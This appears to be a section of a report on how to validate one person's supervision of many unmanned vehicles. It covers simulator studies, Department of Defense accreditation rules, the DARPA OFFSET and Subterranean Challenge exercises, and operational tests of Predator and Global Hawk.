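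A simulator can rank conditions correctly and still be a poor guide to how individuals will perform in real vehicles. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, 30 experienced drivers took a road test with an expert assessor and also drove two simulators. The simulators agreed closely with each other, and harder scenarios affected simulated driving as expected. Yet a driver's performance in the simulators revealed little about the same driver's performance on the road. Drivers who made one kind of error on the road did not reliably make others, so part of the reason may be that driving involves several separate skills. Whatever the reason, the coastguard should be wary of using simulator scores to decide which officers may supervise five aircraft.

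When only the machine is tested, rankings from simulation can carry over very well to physical robots. *H2RBench* (2026) tested methods for teaching robots partly from human demonstrations, in simulation and on a physical robot. Success rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.97 when the robots learned only from robot data, and 0.89 when they also learned from as much human data as possible. The correlations between rankings were 0.94 and 0.85. Nobody supervised the robots, so these figures cover only the machine's part of a supervised system.

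Relative validity is most likely to fail when two designs differ in how they handle something the simulator leaves out. For example, console A might draw each aircraft's position as a clean symbol, while console B also shows how old the position is. In a simulator with a perfect radio link, the age is always zero, so B looks cluttered. At sea, where reports arrive late, B may be the safer console.

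### Simulated and real robots side by side

Podevijn et al. compared people's reactions to real and simulated swarms. Twenty-eight people from a university campus in Brussels watched 20 small wheeled robots move about at random for 60 seconds. Each person saw the swarm as real robots, through a virtual reality headset and on a computer screen, in random order. The participants gave no commands. The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises with stress or excitement, and heart rate, both as changes from rest. Afterwards the participants rated their excitement and pleasure from 1 to 9. The table gives the medians. The sensor readings come from 23 people, because the sensors were not positioned correctly on the other five.

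| Measure | Real robots | Virtual reality | Computer screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in skin conductance (microsiemens) | 4.91 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| Rise in heart rate (beats per minute) | 0.39 | 1.01 | 1.44 |
| Excitement | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Pleasure | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Real robots produced clearly stronger reactions than the screen on every measure except heart rate, where the differences could easily be due to chance. Reactions in virtual reality fell in between, but only the excitement rating was reliably higher than with the screen.

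Podevijn (2017), a doctoral thesis, extended the comparison to workload and reaction time. Both were higher with real robots than with a simulation on a screen, and virtual reality narrowed the gap. A simulator that understates workload and reaction time in this way would lead a buyer to give each operator too many vehicles.

It is less clear how far this applies to remote supervision. In the 2016 experiment by Podevijn et al., participants sat in a corner of the same two-metre square as the real robots but saw the simulated swarm from above on a screen. The two conditions therefore also differed in viewpoint and in whether the robots were physically present. A coastguard officer sees real aircraft on a screen too, so the display may look the same in the simulator and in service. The remaining differences would then be the officer's knowledge that the aircraft are real and any flaws in the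 data they send, which the experiment did not test separately.

Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024), in *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their 29 participants worked with a robot arm to assemble small parts into structures, some in a laboratory and others in a browser, where they dragged the parts with a mouse. The researchers compared the order in which people placed the parts and found the same strategies in both groups. They also found no significant differences in workload or perceived safety.

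With so few people, a real difference could easily go undetected. By the paper's counts for the first task, 7 of 13 people in the laboratory (54%) built the front structure first, compared with 4 of 16 in the simulation (25%). That gap would matter if it were real, but with groups this small it could also be chance. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that finding no difference does not prove the two settings equivalent, but they argue that a difference in behaviour would probably have come with a measurable difference in workload or perceived safety. The small sample weakens this argument, because it was also too small to rule out moderate differences in those measures. 40% of the laboratory group had also worked with robots before, which may have made them less nervous around a real one.

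The two lines of research are compatible, because people may choose the same strategy with simulated robots as with real ones but feel calmer and react faster with the simulated ones. If so, simulators would be better at showing what operators decide than how long they take. This is only a plausible guess, because the samples were small and the tasks very different.

### Predicting real soldiers from simulated ones

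Johnson, Metcalfe and colleagues (2010), in *Human-robot interaction modeling and simulation of supervisory control and situational awareness*, simulated both the vehicles and their operators, using software models of average soldiers supervising an intelligent ground vehicle. The simulated soldiers performed the same tasks in a high-fidelity virtual environment as real soldiers did in a matching field test with military vehicles.

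The predictions matched the real soldiers' performance in some respects, including situation awareness, but not in others. Johnson and colleagues attributed these mixed results largely to the quality of their models' assumptions and of the information available to build the models. To explain where the predictions failed, they used surveys of the soldiers, the experimenters' observations and gaps they already knew about.

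Predicting a field result is a harder test than the one Crandall and colleagues' model passed, because that model predicted performance in the same simulator that had supplied its data. Making the prediction before or alongside the field test, and then looking for the causes of each miss, is also the right way to find out what a simulator lacks. But the explanations came after the results, and only another field test could show whether correcting the models would have helped. The models also represent an average soldier, which is a drawback for safety work, where the main concern is often the slowest operator on a bad day.

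### What a simulator leaves out

Several differences between simulators and service matter especially to someone who supervises from a distance.

- Data arrive late or not at all. A simple simulator shows where each aircraft is, while a real display shows where it was when the last report got through. At 100 km/h, a position that is 30 seconds old is more than 800 metres out. Communication failures also affected DARPA's outdoor swarm exercise.
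- Sensors go wrong in untidy ways. Chur and colleagues list sensor noise, friction and changing surroundings among the things that simulations struggle to reproduce. A simulated camera may ice over all at once, but a real one may blur so slowly that no single moment looks wrong.
- Mistakes have consequences. *Exploring Human-robot Interaction by Simulating Robots* (2022) argues that people can judge safety and trust better with a real robot. An officer who knows that an aircraft could come down on a beach may intervene earlier, which would mean fewer missed faults but more unnecessary recalls.
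- Operators get tired. A volunteer who arrives rested for a one-hour session is a poor substitute for an officer at the end of a twelve-hour shift.
- Serious faults are rare in service, so officers are less on the lookout for them than in a trial.
- Other people interrupt. A lifeboat crew may call with an unclear position while a superior wants an update, whereas messages in an experiment tend to be short, clear and easy to answer.

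Testers can build most of this into a simulator if they are willing to pay for it. They can delay and drop data using recordings from the real radio link, run full shifts, and have a colleague give vague messages over the radio, but the officer will still know that nothing real can crash.

### Mixing real and simulated vehicles

Live, virtual and constructive testing restores some of that realism and costs much less than using a full fleet. The coastguard could set it up as follows for a trial of six aircraft.

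1. One real aircraft searches a stretch of coast, with a safety pilot who can take over.
2. Two people at another site fly virtual aircraft in simulators.
3. A computer runs three constructive aircraft with no pilots at all.
4. A network sends the positions, status reports and camera images of all six to the officer's console in the same format, and carries the officer's commands back.
5. The testers freeze a camera image on one of the constructive aircraft and cut the link to one of the virtual ones, while the officer also handles whatever the real aircraft runs into.

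The trial works best if the officer cannot tell which aircraft is real. If only the real one has jerky video, the officer may watch it more closely and neglect the others. The testers should therefore measure the delays and dropouts on the real link and apply similar ones to the simulated aircraft. They should also feed real wind data into the simulation, since otherwise a squall that pushes the real aircraft off course will leave the simulated ones untouched. If the real aircraft turns to avoid a simulated one, the airspace it turns into must be clear.

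In its manual on operational testing of autonomous systems, the Department of Defense tells testers to combine live systems with virtual and constructive simulation to explore failures and degraded performance safely. It also calls for test strategies to use simulation for rare and dangerous conditions. Testers must record the hardware and software versions in the mixed environment throughout the programme. Without these records, nobody could tell whether officers had improved between two trials or the simulated aircraft had changed.

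### What validation has to show

Operational testers commonly use simulation when a live test of the whole job would be unsafe, infeasible or too expensive, according to the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025). The department's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets the rules for simulations whose results stand in for required live data. Testers must first verify the simulation, which broadly means checking that it works as its designers intended. They must then validate it by comparing it with the real world, and finally accredit it, which means officially accepting it for a particular purpose. The rules cover purely mathematical models, simulators with people in them, and mixtures of live, virtual and constructive simulation.

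Accreditation applies to one intended use and one region of the operational envelope. A simulator the coastguard had accredited for comparing search patterns would need separate accreditation before anyone used it to measure how quickly officers notice faults. The accreditation plan must state in advance how much uncertainty is acceptable, which makes it harder to declare a disappointing match good enough afterwards. The validation plan must list the measures and conditions that testers will compare, and any important conditions they will leave out.

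Testers are not allowed to validate a simulation with the same data they used to build or adjust it. In a pilot study for the assembly experiment, Hümmer and colleagues found that people moved parts faster with a mouse than by hand, so they added a traffic light that made participants wait before picking up the next part. The correction was reasonable, but it meant that a later match in working speed could not count as evidence that the simulation was realistic.

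The manual also distinguishes random error from systematic error, which is a constant bias. If officers notice lost links 25 seconds sooner in the simulator than at sea, running a thousand more simulator sessions will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the bias. Only live data can reveal it. Where testers have no live data, they must address that limitation when they discuss the simulation's results, and the lack of data may prevent the simulation from being accredited for those conditions at all.

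All of this could apply to operators as easily as to aircraft. However, in its separate manual on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense tells testers to focus validation of live, virtual and constructive environments on how faithfully they represent "system performance and environmental considerations". It also wants operational tests to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. A tester could therefore validate the flight model and the weather, then use the simulator to measure reactions that nobody has compared with real ones. In one place the manual counts the human as part of the system, which would make the operator's performance part of system performance, but a busy test team could easily miss this.

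To validate the operator's side of the simulation, the coastguard would have to compare the same officers in matching live and simulated conditions, with half of them starting at sea. The faults at sea can be harmless, such as a frozen video feed that doesn't block the safety pilot's view. The comparison should include how long officers take to notice and correct each fault, which faults they miss, and which aircraft they recall unnecessarily. Workload ratings could be added, but matching ratings alone would show only that the two settings felt equally demanding.

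The coastguard would also have to decide beforehand how large a difference between simulator and sea it could tolerate. Suppose it can accept a difference of 10 seconds in the average time to notice a lost link, and individual officers' differences between the two settings have a standard deviation of 15 seconds. If the true averages are equal, testers need roughly 20 officers for an 80% chance of showing that the average difference is within 10 seconds. For a tolerance of 5 seconds, they need nearly 80. If all the officers fly by day, the result supports using the simulator only for daylight operations.

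## Field exercises with real vehicles

Field exercises include conditions that simulators leave out, such as late data, bad weather and the risk of a crash. They are expensive, so organisers seldom run the same one many times. Some are demonstrations, which show that a team completed a task at least once. Others are measured trials, in which the organisers choose the measures beforehand, compare at least two ways of working and repeat the runs. In one widely reported swarm exercise, one team measured its operators' workload during what was otherwise a demonstration.

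### A mock town at Fort Campbell

In 2017 DARPA began a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) to develop large groups of air and ground robots that small infantry units could use in cities. In *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021), programme manager Timothy Chung said he would prefer a team of two, "a single operator working alongside a swarm commander", to hundreds of soldiers with joysticks.

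According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), two contractors, Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, each built a complete system. Both brought their fleets to the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The site was an army training town about 300 metres across, with roughly 45 buildings as well as power lines and trees. In the scenario, an enemy was developing a biological weapon in the town, and the robots had to scout the area and find and secure important targets. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Northrop Grumman's account, reports that the organisers put up 1,901 printed tags to stand for civilians, bombs, enemy fighters and clues. Some tags had a Bluetooth device beside them that could "disable" any robot that came too close, which then had to stop its task until a "medic" revived it.

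The Raytheon team's work is the better documented, thanks to *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023). The team's vehicles were small and cheap, at roughly $750 to $3,900 each. The operator stood in an upstairs room, out of sight of the vehicles, and wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The operator gave orders, such as to survey a particular building, rather than steering, and the software picked nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. Missions usually started from a plan written beforehand, which the operator released in stages. The vehicles found their own routes, and the aircraft flew home when their batteries ran low.

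The operator sometimes intervened to follow up on the vehicles' findings, and sometimes to deal with vehicles that had stopped responding or got in each other's way. The launch area was crowded, and satellite positioning was not accurate enough to keep the vehicles well separated. A vehicle whose path was blocked first tried to solve the problem itself. If that failed, the operator could nudge it (an aircraft would climb a little and replan), stop it or recall it.

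The team worked from an unheated tent seven days a week, averaging 13.5 hours a day on site. Cold had disrupted the hand controllers at an earlier exercise, so the operators kept them inside their clothes or used hand warmers. The team completed 20 shifts of 1 to 3.5 hours and collected workload data in 12. Four of those 12 took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles because of rain.

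### Counting the vehicles

The team reported using up to 139 aircraft, 44 ground vehicles and 100 simulated vehicles. These are separate maxima, and they are a poor guide to how many vehicles one person supervised. Adams and colleagues give more informative numbers in their detailed descriptions of three shifts.

| Shift | Operators | Real vehicles available | Simulated vehicles available | Vehicles the operators sent out |
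|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | 1 | 91 | 30 | 74 real ones in the first 35 minutes; 103 different ones by the end, including simulated ones |
| 17 November, midday | 1 | 81, after a plan for 118 | 30 to 125 | Over 100 at one stage, all simulated |
| 18 November, afternoon | 2 | 140 | 50 | 110 different ones, including simulated ones |

No single operator sent out 100 real vehicles in any of these shifts. The team had between 27 and 93 real vehicles available in the other single-operator shifts on the site.

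Simulated vehicles also create less work for the supervisor than real ones. At Fort Campbell, simulated vehicles always carried out their orders and could not block one another, while real ones failed to take off, got stuck or lost contact. The operator's screen did not distinguish between the two kinds, but replacing 30 real vehicles with 30 simulated ones removes many of the problems that require a supervisor.

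Public accounts gave larger and simpler numbers. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* (2022) reported that one operator had controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones with Raytheon's system. Adams and colleagues list vehicle numbers for 14 shifts, and the only one with that many real vehicles had two operators. The report could refer to one of the six shifts without listed numbers. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* mentions up to 250 vehicles deployed simultaneously during the project, but the most the team had available in any listed shift was 190, real and simulated together. Buyers should ask whether such a figure counts vehicles owned, parked in the launch area, given an order or moving.

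### How the team estimated workload

The operators wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software used these signals to estimate the operators' cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. It then combined the estimates into a score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more meant overload and 25 or less meant too little to do.

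The fifth kind of workload, visual, was missing because the eye tracker did not fit under the headset. The researchers filled the gap with an average from IMPRINT, the Army's task-network tool, and rescaled the total:

estimate = 100 × (measured parts + average values for missing parts) / 70.4

where 70.4 is the highest total in the IMPRINT model they borrowed. That model, like the software's training data, came from an earlier laboratory study in which one person supervised a single simulated aircraft.

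Because the visual part of the estimate was an average, it stayed the same whether the operator was looking at an empty street or searching among 90 symbols. One of the two operators later judged that vision had contributed 35% of the workload, more than anything else. The constant also kept the total away from the bottom of the scale, which may be one reason the software never classified an operator as underloaded. The noise meter failed in every shift, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values drawn around the average of the good ones.

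Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in the overload range. Adams and colleagues report this as 3.2%, but it is closer to 3.1%. The estimates cover about 17 hours of work by two people, so they amount to far fewer than 12,181 independent results.

The shift with the highest share of overload estimates (72 of 761, or 9.5%) took place in the hotel, with 26 simulated vehicles. The speech figure that day was a substitute value, which may have raised the estimates. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, when the operator was trying to send orders to 30 simulated vehicles while the system kept failing. If these estimates are roughly right, workload at Fort Campbell depended less on the number of vehicles than on how much the operator had to do by hand.

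Both operators gave similar accounts, reporting that their workload rose when they could not rely on the software to choose vehicles and had to select them individually. One felt "red lined" when this went on for long, and one called it tedious and error-prone. Conversations with colleagues outside the headset also interrupted them. In terms of the fan-out formula, every fault lengthened the interaction time.

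Stress probably distorted the estimates too, because it raises the heart rate and the software treated a high heart rate as a sign of physical effort. On 16 November, the software placed one operator's physical workload in the overload range, although the operator was not moving enough to justify that. An experimenter collected the operators' own ratings about every ten minutes on a scale from 1 to 7, and these were generally lower than the software's. The experimenter was distracted and missed the rating due at 12:40 on 17 November, when estimated workload was high.

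Adams and colleagues argue that the estimates rose and fell with what the operators were doing, and the logs for the three shifts largely support this. Their claim concerns relative validity, as the term is used for simulators. It doesn't establish that these operators, with this console, began to make mistakes at 60, so the 3% is weak evidence that overload was rare.

### Losing the picture

The vehicles communicated with the operator over a mobile phone network, which needed a clear line to the base station. On 17 November the network failed repeatedly for the first hour and a half, and each restart also required restarting every vehicle.

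When the real aircraft finally took off, in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, those of one older type began to crash almost immediately. The operator's display was not updating. The operator changed a communication setting to restore it, then tried to recall all aircraft of that type while colleagues were asking for the recall. A simulator could reproduce each of these faults, but someone would have to think of combining them.

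In another case, the position reports fell at least half a minute behind. The operator kept giving orders, knowing that neither the display nor the software assigning the vehicles had accurate positions. "We were flying blind," the operator told the researchers afterwards. The workload figures do not capture this problem, because inaccurate information may not make an operator any busier.

Mixing real and simulated vehicles created a hazard. The software could assign the same job to either kind, and the operator once had to select only simulated aircraft from the launch area, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Testers who follow the advice to hide from operators which aircraft are real therefore need another safeguard, such as a lock that stops the real aircraft from taking off while people are near them.

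### How far the "Yes" goes

Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title, and they have a reasonable case. Two people ran large groups of vehicles for up to three and a half hours at a time, in wind and cold and with unreliable communications, and according to the paper they completed their missions. Small teams had controlled multiple vehicles before, but measuring an operator's workload in such conditions was new and difficult.

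The answer depends on what "a single human" means. Other team members acted as safety spotters, changed batteries and ran the software that assigned the vehicles. One walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive disabled aircraft. The operator was also told which plan to launch and which building to survey, so someone else did part of the goal-setting that Sheridan's definition assigns to the supervisor.

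Northrop Grumman's team divided the work more openly among four people with expert knowledge of the system: a commander who decided what to do, an operator who entered the orders, an engineer who monitored the vehicles' health and an officer in charge of field operations. Eight or nine support staff assisted them. The team reported one user controlling 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Because the ground vehicles could not locate themselves precisely enough to enter buildings, the team mostly took part only in the first phase, reconnaissance. When hardware or automation failed, the operator sometimes could not create new tasks for the vehicles, so they stood idle but still counted towards the 174.

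A second difficulty is judging how well the operators supervised the vehicles. A fan-out figure depends on acceptable performance, but Adams and colleagues measured workload. They do not report what share of the targets the operators found, how long a blocked vehicle waited for help, or how many failures nobody noticed. Northrop Grumman's team did report one such result, about 600 detections in the first 20 minutes of a run with 100 vehicles, but this mostly reflects the vehicles' performance, since they read the tags themselves.

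The tags made the operator's job easier as well. Once a camera had read a tag correctly, the software could identify exactly what it represented and hide it if it was unimportant. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real people and objects would make more errors and might raise the operator's workload. In earlier exercises, their team had found live video of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the connection was slow.

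The evidence indicates only that an operator who helped build the system can, with a support crew, launch and redirect many dozens of vehicles when the software does nearly all the recognising. It doesn't establish whether a trained soldier could do the same, or would notice a vehicle that had malfunctioned without obvious signs.

### Real vehicles and the human readiness level

This progress was uneven across the two readiness scales. The Fort Campbell exercise demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, which is technology readiness level (TRL) 6. TRL 7 would be a generous rating, even if an army training town counts as an operational environment, because the targets were printed and there was trouble with navigation.

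The systems' human readiness level (HRL) was lower than their technology readiness level. From HRL 5 upward, test participants must be independent of the design team. Both of Raytheon's operators had been on the project since October 2017, helped to develop the system and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Northrop Grumman's team also filled every main role with its own experts. On a strict reading, both systems were therefore at HRL 4 at most. The draft standard's matrix rates this combination of technology and human readiness as a high or very high risk.

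More hardware would not have changed this, because the exercise had no representative users and HRL 5 and 6 do not require real vehicles. Having a dozen infantry soldiers use the headset to run a full mission with simulated vehicles during the rainy day at the hotel could have done more for human readiness than adding another 100 drones to the launch area.

The organisers knew this step was missing. Scott Ponsor, a contractor working for DARPA, told Steinquest that at the Army's next experiment, at Fort Benning, a trained soldier would command the swarm in place of an engineer and then assess its technology readiness level. Putting a soldier in command was right, but technology readiness was the wrong scale, because the soldier could best judge whether a soldier can command the swarm.

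Thompson (2022), in *AEWE 2022 hones Army modernization advances at Soldier and small unit level*, reports that American, British and Dutch soldiers gave feedback on 64 technologies at AEWE 2022, including drone swarms. The report gives no separate result for the swarms, so it does not show whether the soldiers managed as well as the engineers had.

### One supervisor by rule

In the Subterranean Challenge, another DARPA programme of the same years, teams sent robots into tunnels, underground buildings and caves to find objects such as backpacks, ropes and dummies representing survivors. According to *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022), a team could use any number of robots, but only one person could command them or see their data. Only robots could enter the course, and other crew members could touch them only in a marked area outside. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*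 (2022) explains that the single-supervisor rule was meant to limit human intervention and push teams towards greater autonomy.

The scoring was also strict. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes the final, held in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021. Each team had an hour and at most 45 attempts to report 40 hidden objects. A report earned a point if it gave the right type of object and a location within five metres of it. The robots' detectors raised many false alarms, so the supervisor had to check detections before using up an attempt. This checking is closer to the coastguard officer's job than reading printed tags is, because the officer also has to decide whether a shape in the water is a person.

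The teams' own papers show how much the supervisors still did. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that team MARBLE scored 18 objects in the final. Its supervisor stepped in manually five times and found seven of the objects using the robots' video. Radio conditions were better than the team had expected, and with a weaker link it would probably have missed some of those seven.

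Software faults could turn a supervisor back into something close to a remote driver. In an earlier round, a robot belonging to CERBERUS, the eventual winner, kept trying to return home because of a bug. *CERBERUS* (2022) reports that the supervisor corrected it more and more often after about 38 minutes, then gave up on autonomous exploration after 54 minutes and set each waypoint by hand. In the early rounds, the supervisor also had to use different computers for different robots, but the team put everything on one computer before the final. Unlike one large demonstration, repeated events with the same rules let a team find a weakness in its supervision and fix it.

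The scores are harder to interpret as evidence about supervision. Team CoSTAR took eight robots to the final event, and its robots deployed as planned in only one run. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) attributes this to limited laboratory access during the pandemic and unexpected failures in the robots' own walking and driving systems. A team with a good supervisor could therefore score low because its robots failed. The supervisors also belonged to teams that had spent years on their systems, so the challenge has the same weakness as OFFSET on the HRL scale.

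### A trial with a comparison

Robinson and colleagues used the challenge's format to measure how much the supervisor adds. They worked with the Australian team CSIRO Data61, which had tied for the top score in the final and lost on the tie-break. In 12 half-hour runs at a test site in Brisbane, three or four ground robots searched for 16 objects. The operator could redirect or drive the robots in half of the runs, and could only confirm or reject what they had found in the other half. Two experienced operators each did both kinds of run on three courses.

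Their run-by-run results give the following numbers of objects found within the half hour.

| Course and operator | Operator could intervene | Robots on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Total, out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

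Robinson and colleagues report 81 for the robots alone, a figure that appears to include two objects the operator confirmed after time ran out.

In three of the six pairs of runs, the robots found as many objects on their own as they did with an operator. Seven of the 11 extra objects found with an operator came from one pair, in which the robots on their own got stuck at a narrow gap and the operator in the matching run got them past it. In the other operator's pair on the same course, the robots found the same number of objects with and without supervision. The supervisor therefore helps mostly by rescuing the occasional run that goes badly, which the average gain of about two objects a run doesn't show. Six pairs are too few to estimate how often that happens.

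Operators rated their mental demand, time pressure and effort higher when they could intervene. They also took longer to look at a new detection, averaging 1 minute 43 seconds, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not intervene. Part of this gap may be due to the order of the runs, because each operator did the supervised run first and had already seen the layout by the second. One operator recalled that taking over from the robots during an earlier run in a cave had made them roll over and damaged them.

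After watching the robots work alone, the operators trusted them more and expected to intervene less. This was reasonable given most of the runs, but in one of the six the robots found fewer than half of the objects. Supervisors who get used to leaving the robots alone may be slow to intervene when the robots perform poorly.

The trial was small, and its conditions were easier than those of a real disaster. Safety staff followed each robot, and the team had placed the radio relays beforehand. Both operators had taken part in about 100 runs. Even so, the trial provides better evidence about the value of supervision than the much larger exercise at Fort Campbell, because it included a score and a comparison.

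### Visitors and repetition

An audience can change what an exercise measures. On 16 November, the Raytheon team planned its shift around invited visitors, who watched for about the first 35 minutes. The team aimed to launch every working vehicle at once and keep as many as possible moving. The operator normally waited for blocked vehicles to clear without intervention, but that day began sending extra orders early to get them out over the town. Fifteen minutes before the start, the operator had rated stress at 7 out of 7.

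While most of the visitors were there, 70 of 432 workload estimates (16%) showed overload, compared with 57 of 1,216 (5%) afterwards. The difference could come from the launch, the unusual plan or nerves, and the data are not enough to separate their effects. The higher rate during the visit still suggests that a demonstration can be both better rehearsed and harder on an operator than ordinary work.

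The audience also saw a small and favourable part of the exercise. DARPA had invited 35 people, mostly from acquisition, research and development. The day after their visit, the network was down and no vehicles were in the air for most of the first hour and a half.

Trials that pair a crewed aircraft with drones can have the same problem. In a 2022 US Army exercise in Utah, one operator controlled 28 drones, launched in four waves of seven, as they hunted simulated enemy positions. A stand-in for a planned crewed scout aircraft oversaw them, according to The War Zone's *28-Drone Swarm Just Led The Way For A Simulated Air Assault Mission*. The exercise showed that the radio links and launch sequence worked on that occasion. The more important question for a pilot is how well one person can supervise drones while flying and avoiding threats. Answering it would require runs with and without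 the drones.

Eight shifts are too few to rule out a high rate of serious failure. Even if all eight of the Raytheon team's measured shifts at the site had gone perfectly, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a serious failure in a shift would still be 31%, because 0.69^8 is about 0.05. This calculation assumes that the shifts were alike, but the fleet, plan, weather and interface changed between them. Three of the shifts also involved a second team's vehicles in the same town, and one of those three had two operators.

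Such an exercise reveals faults that nobody would have thought to simulate. The coastguard could take several from Fort Campbell: a display that runs half a minute late, a restart of the whole fleet mid-mission, and a group of aircraft failing together while the screen is frozen. It could then test a much larger number of its own officers on these faults in a simulator.

In *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, Brown (2023) simulated the crowding of vehicles in the launch area before a field exercise, recorded blockages during it, and afterwards used the mission plan to check the simulation. The same method would work for studying operators if testers also recorded how long each blocked vehicle waited before somebody noticed it.

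## Independent operational tests with typical operators

At Fort Campbell, the engineers who had built the systems also operated them and chose what to measure. In an operational test, a separate organisation plans the trial and judges the results, and people from the units that will receive the system operate it.

### What makes a test operational

Each US armed service has a test agency that is separate from the offices that buy its equipment, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center (AFOTEC). A Pentagon office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the agencies' work on important programmes. Congress created that office in 1983, after malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) to the Secretary of Defense. The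 Director approves test plans and reports the results to the Secretary and to Congress. The office oversaw 219 programmes and approved 50 operational test plans in fiscal year 2001, according to DOT&E's *FY2001 Annual Report* (2002).

The tester has to be independent because a developer who has promised a delivery date has an incentive to interpret ambiguous results favourably. US law also bars the manufacturer's employees from taking part in the operational test of a major programme, except in jobs they would also do in war.

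The equipment tested, including its manuals, should match what the factory will deliver. A prototype that engineers have adjusted by hand may perform better than the production units.

Typical users come from the units that will get the system and have had only the training those units will get. They can include support staff as well as operators. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023), operational tests of cybersecurity must include representative users, who may be maintainers, network administrators or help desk staff. It makes sense to include support staff in tests of a supervised fleet too, since an operator whose console freezes depends on them.

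The missions should also be realistic. In 2010 the US Army tested the Gray Eagle, a large unmanned aircraft, by having an Army unit fly it from Edwards Air Force Base in California for a brigade-sized force training about 110 kilometres away. DOT&E reports that the unit flew 181 hours, at distances of more than 150 kilometres and heights above 22,000 feet. In a test like this, requests can arrive when a real unit needs something rather than when a script calls for them. According to DOT&E's *MQ-1C Gray Eagle UAS*, the Army returned to the same two sites in the summer of 2012 for the aircraft's initial operational test, ahead of a full-rate production decision planned for April 2013.

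Testers mainly judge a system's operational effectiveness and operational suitability. Effectiveness is how well typical users can accomplish their mission with the system under the conditions they expect to meet, including enemy action. Suitability is how well users can keep the system in service, given its reliability, maintenance, safety, training, documentation and fit with the people who work with it. The coastguard's aircraft would be effective if officers using them found boats in trouble, and suitable if the aircraft flew often enough and officers could learn the console in the time the coastguard can spare for training.

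Systems fail on suitability more often than on effectiveness. One year, DOT&E reported on eight systems approaching full-rate production and found seven effective but only four suitable. DOT&E says one cause is that developers did not understand how users would operate and maintain the system.

### Predator in Nevada, 2000

AFOTEC tested the Predator, a medium-altitude unmanned aircraft, at an airfield in Nevada in October 2000. The test used one complete system: four aircraft, a ground control station and the 58 people a squadron planned to send on a deployment. For several months beforehand, the testers collected reliability data from training flights. They then flew two sorties to try specific jobs such as search and rescue, and finally operated continuously for seven days in a simulated deployment.

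Predator pilots used stick and rudder controls, according to DOT&E, so their work was closer to remote driving than to supervision. One part of the test did involve several aircraft at once, because watching a place continuously requires a fresh aircraft to arrive before the last one leaves, and one ground station controls both during the overlap.

The Air Force wanted Predator to keep watch at least 75% of the time at a range of 400 nautical miles, not counting bad weather. From the test data, DOT&E estimated that it could manage 60% if crews used the handover procedures. DOT&E called the procedures confusing and immature, and said the Air Force had developed them solely for the test. The procedures also required an extra pilot, so the station could control one more aircraft, but no pilot supervised more aircraft than before. Shortly after the test, the local commander stopped crews from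 using the procedures.

The testers had 16 reports of mission-critical deficiencies by the end, many related to human factors. DOT&E found the system hard to learn, which affected training and missions, and maintainers found their technical manuals inadequate. The annual report does not list the 16 deficiencies, so designers of other consoles can learn little from them.

DOT&E concluded that Predator was neither effective nor suitable as tested. AFOTEC, which had run the test, called it effective "but not without limitations and difficulties" and suitable despite continuing problems with reliability. The two organisations agreed on the limitations but disagreed about how much they mattered for the missions in the Air Force's written requirements, which covered poor weather, distant targets and continuous surveillance.

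The Air Force had deployed earlier Predators almost continuously since 1996, and commanders found them useful. By the definitions of the readiness scales, the technology had reached TRL 9 before this test found its human factors deficient. DOT&E explains that units in the field used Predator only within its known limits and had developed workarounds that were somewhat effective but often cumbersome. Because the aircraft failed to meet its requirements but succeeded at the easier jobs commanders gave it, a buyer can learn more from the list of limits than from the verdict.

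The test itself was also flawed. Weather and range closures cut the flying to nearly half of what the testers had planned. The testers did not seek feedback on the images from the strike crews and planners who would have used them. The operators routinely trained over the same ranges, so they faced few surprises and probably had an easier job than they would over unfamiliar ground.

### Global Hawk in Australia, 2001

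Global Hawk is closer to supervisory control because it flies a planned route by itself while a ground crew manages the mission. In an early assessment in February 2001, DOT&E rated it "potentially" effective and suitable, a label for systems that have not yet had their full operational test. Several areas needed improvement, including mission planning, training plans and in-flight re-tasking, which is one of the operator's main interventions.

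Two months later, the Air Force took Global Hawk to Australia for a joint exercise and further demonstration flights. The aircraft completed 13 of 14 planned sorties in 46 days, flying 287 hours. The ground station accidentally lost power twice, causing a complete loss of supervision, which few tests include. Each time, the aircraft flew its programmed profile correctly while the staff brought a backup generator on line.

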